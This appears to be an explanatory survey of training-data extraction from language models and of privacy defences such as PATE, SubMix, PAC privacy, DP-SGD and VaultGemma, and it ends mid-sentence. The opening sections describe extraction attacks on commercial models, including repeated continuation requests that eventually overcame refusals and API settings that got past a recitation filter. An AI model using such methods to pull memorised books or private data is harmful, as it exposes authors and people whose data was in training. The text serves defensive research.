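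The researchers estimated that further queries could extract over ten times as much from ChatGPT. One open model was still producing new memorized passages almost in proportion to its output after several hundred billion tokens. Where the yield grows that steadily, halving an attacker's token allowance roughly halves it, but there is no level below which nothing leaks.

The attack didn't work on any other commercial model the researchers tested. They gave OpenAI 90 days to address it before publishing. By 2025, Ahmed and colleagues could choose a book and extract continuous passages more than ten times as long as the longest from 2023.

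Another approach is to fine-tune a commercial model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, then prompted them with plot summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning. It reported that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper objects that this figure counts matches of only five words, and that the summaries may have supplied some of those words. The objection to the 85–90% figure is convincing, but the study also found continuous passages of up to about 460 words, which Cooper accepts as extraction.

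A token cap would restrict this method much more than it would restrict the piece-by-piece approach. The experiment generated 100 answers for every excerpt, so the total output was about 100 times the length of each book. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o part of the experiment alone cost at least $11,500 for 81 books. The attacker would also need a copy of the book to write the summaries and put the fragments in order.

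### What refusals and filters achieved

GPT-4.1's refusals stopped extraction at the end of *Harry Potter*'s first chapter, after 31 requests to continue. No practical request cap would have stopped it that early. But the model sometimes granted a request that it had previously refused. A more persistent version of the test, which also used more of the book's own text, extracted more. Across all the experiments on that book, the cost of continuing rose from $1.37 to $22.36.

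Refusals can also make a request cap more useful, because the attacker has to make more requests before getting any text. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts to start on *Harry Potter*, so a permanent cap of 5,000 requests would have stopped that run before it extracted anything. The same cap would have allowed the runs on the other three models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which needed 258 attempts to start. GPT-4.1 also took 9,949 attempts for *The Hunger Games* but only 24 for *The Hobbit* and 5 for *The Great Gatsby*, so a provider couldn't rely on refusals to use up an attacker's budget.

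The other safeguards had mixed results. In early tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's API stopped returning text after several requests, citing a safeguard against reciting copyrighted material, but the researchers found settings that let them continue. Grok 3 refused only once, at the 24th request to continue *1984*, after reproducing nearly 10% of the book.

Unlike a request cap, filters and refusals can block a page of *Harry Potter* while letting a customer generate a hundred pages of new text, but they have to recognize the protected text. *SCOPE* (2025) describes a filter that checks the output against a list of word sequences from protected works. The filter stops exact copies, but paraphrases and small edits can get past it. A provider that wanted to protect private emails this way would first have to identify them in the training data and add them to the list.

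Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on September 9, 2025. When the 90-day disclosure period ended, their method still worked on some of the systems. There appears to be no published test of this kind on models released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, which had models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol write new papers from the titles and abstracts of published ones. Apart from text in the abstracts, the papers by GPT models shared almost no 13-word sequences with the originals, some of which had probably been in the training data. This suggests that the models rarely copy long passages in ordinary use, but the study did not test deliberate extraction.

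## Adding noise to each answer so that a budget can be charged

A cap on tokens limits how much text an attacker can get, but not what the answers reveal about any one record. Private prediction can limit what they reveal. The provider trains its models in the usual way, then adds random noise to every answer. Each answer then has a finite ε, so the provider can use a privacy filter to add up the privacy losses and stop answering at a set budget, as the hospital does with its counts.

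### Noisy votes

The best-known method is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for classifiers, which are models that pick one label from a fixed list. Suppose the hospital offers an API that labels scans as healthy or suspicious.

1. It divides its training records into 250 parts that don't overlap, with everything from one patient in the same part.
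2. It trains a separate model on each part.
3. When a customer sends a scan, all 250 models vote for a label, and the hospital counts the votes.
4. It adds fresh random noise to each count.
5. It returns the label with the higher noisy count and keeps the counts secret.

Adding or removing one patient changes the training data of only one model. However much that model changes, it still has one vote, so at worst one count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1. The hospital therefore doesn't need to know how a neural network reacts to a record, the unknown that prevented a useful bound for an ordinary model's answers.

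With Laplace noise of scale b on each count, an answer has an ε of at most 2/b, so a scale of 20 gives ε = 0.1. At that scale, the noise reverses a 190-to-60 vote among the models about 0.3% of the time and a 130-to-120 vote about 38% of the time.

With PATE, the hospital can justify a budget of 10,000 requests. For a total ε of 10 with δ = 10⁻⁵, each count needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 80 votes. With that noise, a unanimous vote still returns the correct winner about 98.6% of the time, and a 190-to-60 vote does so about 87% of the time. The hospital also loses accuracy because each model learns from only 1/250 of the records. If many patients' files contain the same secret, many models can learn it and vote for it, so the guarantee weakens as group privacy describes.

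Larger query budgets are harder to support. Zhu and colleagues tested a PATE-style system on six datasets with a total guarantee equivalent to ε = 1, using the number of parts that worked best. As the number of queries grew, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing on all six. People therefore mostly use PATE to label a modest set of public examples, then train a "student" model on those labels. Because of differential privacy's post-processing property, the student can answer any number of queries without further privacy loss.

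### Every token is a release

A language model makes a separate release for every token, so a 500-token reply counts as 500 releases, whereas a classifier releases one label per request. At ε = 0.01 per token and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the first term of the advanced composition formula is √(2 × 500 × 11.5) × 0.01, or about 1.07, and the second is about 0.05, which gives one reply a total ε of about 1.1.

| Output | Tokens | Total ε, basic rule | Total ε, advanced composition |
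|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 500 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 100 replies | 50,000 | 500 | 16 |
| 10,000 replies | 5 million | 50,000 | 610 |

A customer using Anthropic's Start tier at its full 100,000 output tokens a minute would reach the total of 16 in 30 seconds. Fitting 10,000 replies into a total ε of 10 requires an ε of at most 0.0008 per token, even with concentrated accounting. PATE would then need noise with a standard deviation of about 1,800 votes, which would obscure the votes of 250 models. Noise also damages text more than labels, because it can cause any of about 50,000 tokens to be chosen, and a wrong token becomes part of the prompt for the next one.

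Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *SubMix*, mixed in the predictions of a public model, which never saw the private text, instead of adding noise. They divided the users' text into parts, split each part into two halves with no user's text in both, and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each half. If the two copies make similar predictions for the next token, the prediction probably doesn't depend on any one user, and SubMix follows them closely. If they differ, it gives more weight to the public model.

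Suppose Alice's message about her scan is in one half. The model trained on that half gives "Friday" a probability of 0.9, while the other half's model and the public model give it 0.1. The two private models' probabilities differ by a factor of nine. Mixing each private model separately with the public one, with 10% of the weight on the private model and 90% on the public one, changes these probabilities to 0.18 and 0.1, which differ by a factor of 1.8.

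Before releasing a token, SubMix computes how much removing each part would change the final probabilities and deducts that amount from the part's budget. Once any part's budget runs out, the public model answers everything from then on.

Ginart and colleagues measured prediction quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens that remain plausible to a model at each step. On Wikipedia text, the public GPT-2 had a perplexity of 37.5, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 20.0. SubMix achieved 26.9 over 1,024 tokens at ε = 2. That is about 60% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, but 1,024 tokens is only enough for two 500-token replies, shared among all users. SubMix still improved on the public model over 10,240 tokens.

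SubMix's guarantee at ε = 2 is weaker than standard differential privacy at ε = 2. Its ε is a Rényi divergence of order 2, and an ordinary Rényi guarantee of that size converts to a standard ε of 13.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. SubMix also compares only the actual dataset with the same dataset minus one part, whereas differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets. When SubMix stops also depends on the private text, though Ginart and colleagues consider this leak small and show how to bound it. SubMix does not protect the web text used to train GPT-2 originally.

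They also fine-tuned models on sentences of the form "My number is", followed by a random code of two to five digits. Ordinary fine-tuned GPT-2 produced a real code in at least 90% of attempts. SubMix prevented this attack even at ε = 100, which guarantees practically nothing. The formal bound can therefore allow far more leakage than a particular attack achieves.

### A known limit on each document's influence

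More recent work often protects documents in the prompt instead of training data. In *InvisibleInk*, Vinod and colleagues generate a new text based on B private documents, such as medical notes. To choose each token, they run the model once with each document and once with none. They measure how much each document shifts the logit of every candidate token, clip the shifts to between −C and C, and average them over the documents. They then add the average to the logits from the run without documents and sample the next token from the result.

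Replacing one document with an empty text changes no averaged logit by more than C/B, which gives a proven value of Δ. With C = 1, a temperature of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, concentrated accounting gives a 500-token text the following total:

| Private documents (B) | Model runs per token | Total ε |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 17 |
| 32 | 33 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 101 | 1.1 |

Clipping the shifts instead of the raw logits allows a small C. In medical notes, more than 95% of the shifts were within about 1 of zero, while clipping the raw logits with as little distortion required a C of about 8. The previous method clipped raw logits and needed at least 50 to 100 documents to produce coherent text.

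Vinod and colleagues also leave out unlikely tokens without making the privacy loss infinite. They choose the permitted tokens using only the run without documents, so no private document can change which tokens are permitted. They also lower the cutoff slightly to keep tokens that a private document might make more likely.

A provider could apply the same approach to training data by fine-tuning separate models on separate parts of it. But SubMix and *InvisibleInk* both need a public model whose own training data requires no protection. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its notes can meet this requirement, but a company trying to prevent extraction of the web text used to train its main model has no such public model.

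### PAC privacy

PATE adds the same amount of noise whether or not its models agree, because differential privacy must cover the worst case. Zhu and colleagues instead use PAC ("probably approximately correct") privacy, in which the amount of noise depends on how much the answer varies between possible training sets.

The method forms 128 overlapping subsets from a pool of records, with each record in exactly 64 of them. It trains a model on every subset and secretly picks one subset at random as the real training set. It assumes that the attacker knows all the records and all 128 models, but not which subset is real. Because each record is in half of the subsets, the attacker starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether a given record is in the real training set.

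They measure privacy loss as mutual information. If S is the real training set and R the answer, this is

I(S; R) = E[ ln( P(R | S) / P(R) ) ],

where the average runs over the random choice of S and the noise. It is zero if the answer is independent of the choice of training set. If the answer reveals the choice completely, it is ln 128, or about 4.85.

For each query, the system collects the labels of all 128 models, adds Gaussian noise to the real model's label and returns the most likely class. If all the models give the same label, no noise is needed. If a share p of them gives one label and the rest give another, a budget of b for the answer requires noise with variance p(1 − p)/b, measured along the line between the two labels. At b = 2⁻³², if just one of the 128 models gives a different label, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 5,800. The two labels are 1.4 apart on this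 scale, so the answer is almost a random choice between them.

This explains why accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, fell only from 88.35% to 87.79% when the budget per query was cut from 2⁻¹² to 2⁻³², a factor of about a million. Once the noise has made every disputed answer nearly random, adding more makes little difference, and the undisputed answers still need none.

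### Why simple addition fails, and the theorem that repairs it

Calibrating each answer's noise separately and adding up the budgets doesn't work against an attacker who chooses questions based on earlier answers. The total loss from two answers is

I(S; R₁, R₂) = I(S; R₁) + I(S; R₂ | R₁).

Calibrating the noise for each answer separately limits I(S; R₂), the loss to someone who hasn't seen the first answer. The second term, the loss to someone who has seen it, can be much larger. Suppose earlier answers have narrowed 128 possible training sets to two, both equally likely. The attacker finds a question that the model trained on one of those two sets answers differently from the other 127 models. Noise based on all 128 possibilities uses p = 1/128, but for this attacker p is 1/2. The noise variance is therefore about 32 times too small, and the answer reveals about 32 times as much as the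 provider deducted from the budget.

Under an earlier theorem, the provider could either add noise for the worst case, which gives up the advantage over differential privacy, or accept a total that grows with the square of the number of queries.

Zhu and colleagues' solution is for the provider to keep track of what the best possible attacker would know. It stores a probability for each of the 128 training sets, updates these by Bayes' rule after every noisy answer, and calculates the next answer's noise from the updated probabilities. Each conditional term is then at most that answer's budget, which gives

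I(S; R₁, …, R_T) ≤ b₁ + b₂ + … + b_T.

The theorem holds however the attacker chooses queries, as long as they learn about the real training set only through the answers. The total grows in proportion to the number of queries, as Rényi divergences do. At 2⁻³² per query, a million queries add up to 10⁶/2³², or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴.

Mutual information also limits membership inference. If an attacker starts at 50% and ends with a success rate of s, then a total budget of B implies

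s ln(2s) + (1 − s) ln(2(1 − s)) ≤ B.

For s close to ½, the left side is about 2(s − ½)², so s is at most about ½ + √(B/2). With B = 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, the square root is 0.0108, which caps success at 51.08%. After 10,000 queries the cap is 50.11%. The cap reaches 73.1%, the limit that differential privacy gives at ε = 1, after about 477 million queries.

Zhu and colleagues simulated an attacker who queried up to a million images from the pool and drew the best possible conclusions from the answers. At 2⁻¹² per query, the attacker identified the training images perfectly after 600,000 queries, but at 2⁻³² it did no better than guessing after a million. They note that better-chosen queries might reveal more, though never more than the theorem allows.

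The cost in accuracy depends on the task:

| Dataset | Trained on all records | Trained on a random half, no noise | With noise, 2⁻³² per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 87.4% | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.4% | 95.8% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 84.0% | 77.8% | 56.1% |
| IMDb film reviews | 87.1% | 85.1% | 69.1% |
| AG News | 91.6% | 90.4% | 79.3% |

The noise reduces the system's accuracy only slightly on census data, where the models nearly always agree. It reduces accuracy by about 16 percentage points on film reviews, where random guessing would be right half the time.

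The system has to stop answering queries when its budget runs out. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues used the system to label 210,000 public images, kept the roughly 40% of labels that were very unlikely to have resulted from the noise, and trained a student model on them. The student reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than the noisy system. It can answer any number of queries while its cap on membership inference stays at 50.49%.

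### What PAC privacy leaves unprotected

The guarantee depends on the assumed distribution of training sets. The attacker starts at 50% because the provider leaves out a random half of its records. If the provider trained on all its records and attackers knew this, there would be no uncertainty for the noise to preserve.

It is also an average, so a hypothetical system that revealed its entire choice of training set once in about 21,000 runs, and otherwise revealed nothing, would stay within the total for a million queries. Zhu and colleagues describe the 51.08% cap as matching ε = 0.04 with δ = 10⁻⁵, but the match covers only membership inference, not differential privacy's other guarantees.

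The most serious limitation for extraction is that PAC privacy protects only which records were chosen. The proof assumes the attacker already knows the records' contents, so the theorem doesn't prevent the answers from revealing those contents to someone who doesn't know them.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) extends the method to text. It uses 128 versions of a small GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on overlapping halves of 2,064 records, nearly all of them Wikipedia articles. For each token, a public model proposes 200 candidates and every version votes for one. The versions share the same random numbers when sampling their votes, because with independent sampling even identical versions would disagree and the system would add unnecessary noise. At a budget of 2⁻³² per token, the system kept at least 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning. The 51.08%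 cap now applies after a million tokens, or 2,000 replies of 500 tokens, and rises to about 52.4% after 10,000 such replies.

The researchers also made some of the versions memorize a planted record. The system produced the record at about the same rate whether or not the real version had memorized it, so an attacker could not tell from the output whether it had, as the membership guarantee requires. The record could still be extracted because the system may release any token that at least one of the 128 versions voted for.

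PATE's noise would work better here. PATE trains each model on a separate part of the data and adds noise to the count of the models' votes. If a phone number appears in only one part, only one model can have learned it, and that model's vote rarely decides the outcome.

### Ways of charging less

If the models agree, the winning answer probably doesn't depend on any one record, so providers could reasonably deduct less from the privacy budget for it. A later version of PATE does this for a classifier's training records, and gives no answer when the vote is too close. For documents in a prompt, Amin and colleagues' method uses the public model's token whenever the private and public predictions are close enough, so only the other tokens use the full amount of budget.

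These savings depend on the private data, so the provider can't say in advance how many answers the budget will cover. Comparing the private and public predictions also uses private data, so Amin and colleagues add noise to the comparison too. Agreement among the models doesn't prove that an answer is harmless, because they will all vote for an employee's phone number if every part of the data contains it.

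Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani deduct the full 2⁻³² from the budget even when the vote is unanimous and reveals nothing. They estimated the actual loss at about 17% of the total charged, so a method that could safely charge only the actual loss might allow about six times as many tokens.

#### Charging the realized cost

In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) charge the budget according to the work each query turned out to need. They consider services that generate several candidate replies, score them with a reward model and return a good one. The reward model learned from people's judgements about which of two replies is better, and the choice of reply can reveal whose judgements those were.

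The PrivITP method adds noise to the scores and checks candidates one at a time until it accepts one. The privacy loss for each query depends on the number of candidates checked, which is usually small, rather than on the maximum allowed. PrivITP stops when the realized losses have used up the total budget. In a test with up to 16 candidates per query and a total budget of ε = 50, it answered about three times as many mathematics questions as it did when every query was charged for all 16 candidates.

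An ε of 50 allows one person's judgements to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. The calculation also assumes a known limit on how much one person's data can change a score. Most importantly, PrivITP protects only the judgements used to train the reward model. The language model writes the candidates without any noise, so an email it has memorized can appear in them without using any of the privacy budget.

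#### Protecting only some tokens

*Privacy-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) protects documents that a system retrieves from a database to answer a question. The method clips the logits and adds more noise when the model is uncertain about the next token. When the model is confident, the method adds only minimal noise and leaves the token out of the accounting. The reported ε therefore covers only the tokens classed as high-risk, and the others have no formal guarantee.

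In verbatim copying, confident predictions are often more likely to expose text than uncertain ones, because a model usually assigns a high probability to each next token of a passage it is copying. Wang and colleagues reason that uncertain predictions are more likely to expose rare or sensitive text, so their method may exempt the tokens that leak.

The results are consistent with this concern. Without protection, 235 of 250 extraction prompts aimed at a collection of medical conversations led Llama 2 7B to copy retrieved text verbatim, and 168 still did with protection. Stricter settings removed all the leakage but made the output unusable.

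Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their ε is not a worst-case bound even for the protected tokens, because the private text determines which tokens get noise and how much. This ε describes the noise the system added to one reply, so it can't serve as a fixed amount to deduct from the budget for each query.

Another way to protect only some tokens is to mark them beforehand. *DP-Fusion* (2025) rewrites a document while limiting the influence of chosen tokens, such as names and addresses. At ε = 0 these tokens have no influence on the rewrite, and larger values of ε preserve more of the text's quality. This gives a real bound for the marked tokens, but someone has to find every sensitive token first.

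### When the budget runs out

The methods differ in what they protect and in what a customer receives once the budget is gone.

| Method | Data protected | When the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|
| PATE | A classifier's training records | Labelling stops; a student model can take over |
| SubMix | Text used for fine-tuning | The public model answers |
| PAC-private labels | Which records the provider chose for training | Answers stop, unless a student model takes over |
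| PAC-private text | Which records the provider chose for fine-tuning | A public fallback supplies the tokens |
| *InvisibleInk* | Documents in the prompt | The length limit fixes the cost of each text in advance |
| PrivITP | Judgements used to train the reward model | Answers stop |
| Privacy-aware decoding | Some tokens' use of retrieved documents | The system reports an ε for each reply |

When the budget runs out, the service can switch to a model trained only on public data. This causes no further privacy loss, but customers lose whatever the private data added. For a hospital assistant fine-tuned on clinical notes, that added value may be why customers pay for the service. Ordinary questions use up the budget just as attacks do, and if customers share a budget, it runs out for all of them at once.

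### Private prediction or private training?

A provider could instead add noise during training, so that later answers use no more of the privacy budget. Adding noise to predictions means dividing the budget among all the answers. According to Zhu and colleagues, Laurens van der Maaten and Awni Hannun compared the two methods in 2020 and found that adding noise during training worked better in many settings.

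Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about earlier methods for text. At ε = 2, private training and two forms of noisy voting all failed to improve on the public GPT-2, even for a single token. At a much larger ε, private training beat both voting methods. SubMix beat all three over 1,024 tokens, but its guarantee is weaker. Ginart and colleagues also noted that other researchers had just made private training much more effective by using very large batches of text.

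*Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) uses private prediction to write synthetic examples for prompts, but still describes it as likely to perform worse than private fine-tuning. The practical advantage of private prediction is that it can use a model someone else has already trained, which avoids the expense of training a large model with noise.

Zhu and colleagues report 87.79% on CIFAR-10, higher than the 72.32% for the best private training from scratch at ε = 1. This looks like a reversal, but private training gives a stronger kind of guarantee. When both approaches could use public images, private training reached 94.7% at ε = 1, ahead of the student's 91.86%.

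## Adding noise in training so that queries cost nothing more

In private training, the provider adds noise to the calculations that set the model's weights. Composition adds up the privacy loss over training steps, not over requests, so training uses the whole privacy budget before any customer sends a request.

### How DP-SGD works

In an ordinary training step, a program takes a batch of texts and computes a gradient for each one. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, and it gives the direction in which to change the weights so that the model predicts that text better. The program averages the gradients and moves the weights slightly in that direction. The standard private method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), modifies this procedure. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, describe a common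 version:

1. Include each training example in the batch with a small fixed probability, independently of the others.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
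4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights.
5. Repeat with a new batch and fresh noise.

With clipping, Alice's message can't move the sum by more than C, which is a proven limit on one record's influence that ordinary training lacks. Each step is then a noisy sum, much like the hospital's noisy count. Later steps start from weights that her message may have affected, but the composition theorems still hold when each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

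Sampling each batch at random lowers the privacy loss further. A step that leaves out Alice's message reveals nothing about it, and outsiders don't know which steps included it. If a step has a privacy loss of ε₀ when her message is certain to be in the batch, including it with probability q reduces the loss to ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)). With ε₀ = 1 and q = 0.001, the loss is about 0.0017.

### Why later queries are free

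Once training ends, every answer depends only on the weights, the prompt and the randomness in decoding. Answering doesn't use the training data again, so the post-processing rule applies and the total ε stays the same however many requests a customer sends. This holds even if the customer sets the temperature to zero, reads the token probabilities and pools the answers with other customers, or if the provider publishes the weights.

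Greedy decoding rules out a finite ε for an ordinary model, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee of a privately trained one. The weights still determine each answer, but the noise in training has already made the weights random. The provider therefore needs no query budget to keep the differential privacy guarantee, though it may still want one to manage costs or prevent abuse.

Privacy loss adds up if the provider trains on the same texts again, for example for next year's model. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that composition also limits extraction from several models released together. Under the basic composition rule, five versions with ε = 2 each have a total ε of 10 for any text used in all five. The provider therefore still needs a privacy ledger, but it records training runs instead of queries.

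### What an attacker can reconstruct

To turn ε into a limit on extraction, one also needs p₀, the chance that an attacker would guess the secret text without the model having trained on that record. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, prove that the attacker's chance of success is at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ.

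The case δ = 0 follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the attacker studies the model for as long as they like and settles on one guess. Before they saw the model, the guess had a probability p₀ of being right. The finished model is at most e^ε times as likely to arise from the guessed text as from any alternative, so the probability that the guess is right is now at most

p₀e^ε / (p₀e^ε + 1 − p₀).

Dividing the top and bottom by p₀ gives the formula. With a positive δ, the bound holds on average over training runs, not for each finished model.

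If the training data contains several copies of the secret, group privacy multiplies ε by the number of copies. The table shows the highest possible chance of success when ε = 1 for each copy and δ = 0.

| Chance of guessing beforehand (p₀) | One copy | Five copies | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One in a million | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00015 | 0.02 |
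| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% | practically 100% |

Swanberg and colleagues define neighbouring datasets by replacing a record. For datasets that differ by adding or removing a record, Che and colleagues give a slightly weaker bound, the smaller of e^ε p₀ and 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − p₀). The two papers' bounds are almost equal for rare secrets, but at ε = 1 and p₀ = 0.5 Che and colleagues' bound allows 82% instead of 73%.

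Che and colleagues also let the attacker send any number of prompts and change them after each answer. The bound depends only on how many final guesses the attacker may submit, because p₀ becomes the chance that the best list of that length contains the secret. If the attacker has one guess and the provider wants to keep the chance of success below 1% at ε = 1, a secret with a single copy must be harder to guess than one in 272. Each further copy multiplies the 272 by e. A random ten-digit phone number would meet this requirement with up to 18 copies.

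Real secrets are often easier to guess than random digits. Swanberg and colleagues calculated the ε needed to protect the most guessable secret in each of three categories. They measured the attacker's advantage as (success − p₀)/(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the chance of guessing the secret without the model. The advantage is 0 if the model doesn't help and 1 if the attacker is certain to succeed. To keep it below 0.05 with δ = 10⁻⁵, ε can be at most 17.8 for a random nine-digit number, 2.37 for names in the Enron emails, and 0.25 for nine-digit passwords chosen by people. The password limit is so low because some passwords, such as 123456789, are very common.

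The formula also assumes that the records are independent, which is often false for text. For example, an email and a reply that quotes it are separate records that share text. Even where the formula applies, the actual risk may be lower. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) derived limits directly from the algorithm's settings and found that two algorithms with the same ε can differ in how well they resist reconstruction.

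### Does a small ε prevent extraction?

Liu and colleagues argue that low distinguishability neither implies low extractability nor is necessary for it. A model's distinguishability is how well an attacker can tell whether a record was in its training data.

Their proof compares two upper limits. With δ = 0, an attacker's advantage at telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), while the reconstruction bound limits extraction. At ε = 0.1 the first limit is only 0.05. But if p₀ is 0.9, as it might be for a famous line, the second is 0.91. The limit on extraction is the higher of the two whenever

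p₀ > (e^ε − 1)/(3e^ε − 1),

which is 0.24 at ε = 1 and never more than a third. For texts that are harder to guess, the limit on distinguishing is higher.

Comparing upper limits doesn't prove the claim, because an actual model may stay well below either, so simple examples are more convincing. If a provider removes one web page that quotes "To be, or not to be" and retrains, the new model will still complete the line, so the line is extractable although nobody can tell whether the page was used. Conversely, suppose training on Alice's message raises the probability of her phone number from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶. Someone who already knows the number and can see token probabilities has strong evidence that the message was in the training data, but someone who doesn't know it would need about 693,000 attempts for a 50% chance of extracting it.

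Che and colleagues accept that the two risks can differ and identify where differential privacy stops helping. If an attacker can extract a text from an ε-private model with probability above τ, where τ is at most one half, then someone without the record could already have guessed it with probability above τ/e^ε. At ε = 1, a text that can be extracted more than 10% of the time must have had a p₀ of at least 3.7%. They also construct private procedures that reach this bound, so no general theorem can improve it.

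Differential privacy therefore limits the extraction of a rare secret that appears once, and Liu and colleagues' objection applies mainly to text that is famous, predictable or duplicated. For example, differential privacy would do little to stop someone from extracting *Harry Potter*, which people quote all over the web. Lowering ε barely helped with 10-token runs in Liu and colleagues' Enron experiment, perhaps because many short phrases in office emails are easy to guess.

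### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD and released with open weights. Google packed the 13 trillion tokens of training data into sequences of 1,024 tokens. The privacy unit is one sequence, and the guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Training took 100,000 steps with σ of about 0.61 and an average of 518,000 sequences per batch. The 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence had roughly a one in 24,500 chance of being in any given batch and took part in about four steps on average. If every sequence had instead been in every batch, concentrated accounting would give a total ε of about 136,000. The large batches helped the model learn because they spread the noise over about half a million gradients.

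Google ran the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages and found no exact matches, and no approximate matches within an edit distance of 10%. All the Gemma models trained without differential privacy showed some memorization on this test.

The guarantee applies only to individual training sequences. At ε = 2, a one-in-a-million secret in a single sequence has at most about a seven-in-a-million chance of extraction. But the training mix could include the same document up to seven times, and Google counted each copy as a separate unit. Seven copies have a combined ε of 14, which raises the limit to about 55%. A novel of 111,000 tokens fills at least 109 sequences, so the guarantee is meaningless for the novel as a whole.

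The noise made the model considerably worse. Google compared it with GPT-2, from 2019, and with a similar model trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Models trained with DP-SGD learn less general knowledge because the method treats a fact found on one page the same as a secret found on one page. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data.

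Privately trained models often state something false instead of leaving the fact out. Ramesh and colleagues asked models to write Wikipedia articles on scientific topics and compared their claims with the real articles using an automated checker. The checker accepted 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3 1B's. The researchers found that noise in fine-tuning spreads probability over more tokens, which makes wrong answers more likely.

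### Private fine-tuning

An approach that takes less computation is to start with a model trained without noise and apply DP-SGD only when fine-tuning it on private data. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, Google has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters this way internally. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does the same for a model that completes programmers' code. The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, so an attacker can still extract whatever the original model memorized.

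In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested how well this protects repeated secrets. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, with 1 to 50 copies of each, and prompted the models with the text that preceded each secret. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with clipped gradients but no noise, and full DP-SGD at ε = 5. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

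| Model | Copies of each secret | Extracted, ordinary | Extracted, clipping only | Extracted, DP-SGD | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 64.4% | near 0% | 0% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 88.1% | 40.8% | 0% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 50 | 45.8% | about 45% | 0% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

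VaultGemma's private pretraining did not protect data that the researchers added later without noise. Clipping alone was unreliable. With it, Llama leaked almost nothing when the training data held 10 copies of each secret but leaked every secret at 50 copies, and Gemma 3 leaked more than it did without clipping. With DP-SGD, none of the 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded across all models, training runs and numbers of copies. Sampling ten answers per secret also extracted none.

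This is much better than the guarantee ensures. With 50 copies of a record, an ε of 5 per record becomes 250, which is too large to rule anything out. Noor and colleagues note that stronger prompts or more samples might still extract something. The protection also reduced VaultGemma's accuracy to about the level of random guessing among three possible answers.

A provider that wants to protect people instead of single records can use user-level training. One way is to limit how many examples each user contributes and add enough noise to cover a group of that size. With an ε of 0.1 per email and a limit of 10 emails, each sender has an ε of at most 1. This loses data, since the most prolific Enron sender would contribute only 10 of 5,049 emails. The other way is to sample users instead of examples and clip the combined gradient of each user's texts. Chua and colleagues evaluated both for fine-tuning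 language models. Ganesh and colleagues point out that the well-studied methods assume each example belongs to one user, which is not true of an email thread.

### Checking the stated ε

A programming mistake can invalidate the guarantee, for example if the software clips the average gradient instead of each example's gradient. Privacy audits look for such mistakes by running an attack. The auditor inserts marked examples, called canaries, into the training data and keeps similar ones out. An attack then tries to tell the two groups apart. Differential privacy requires that

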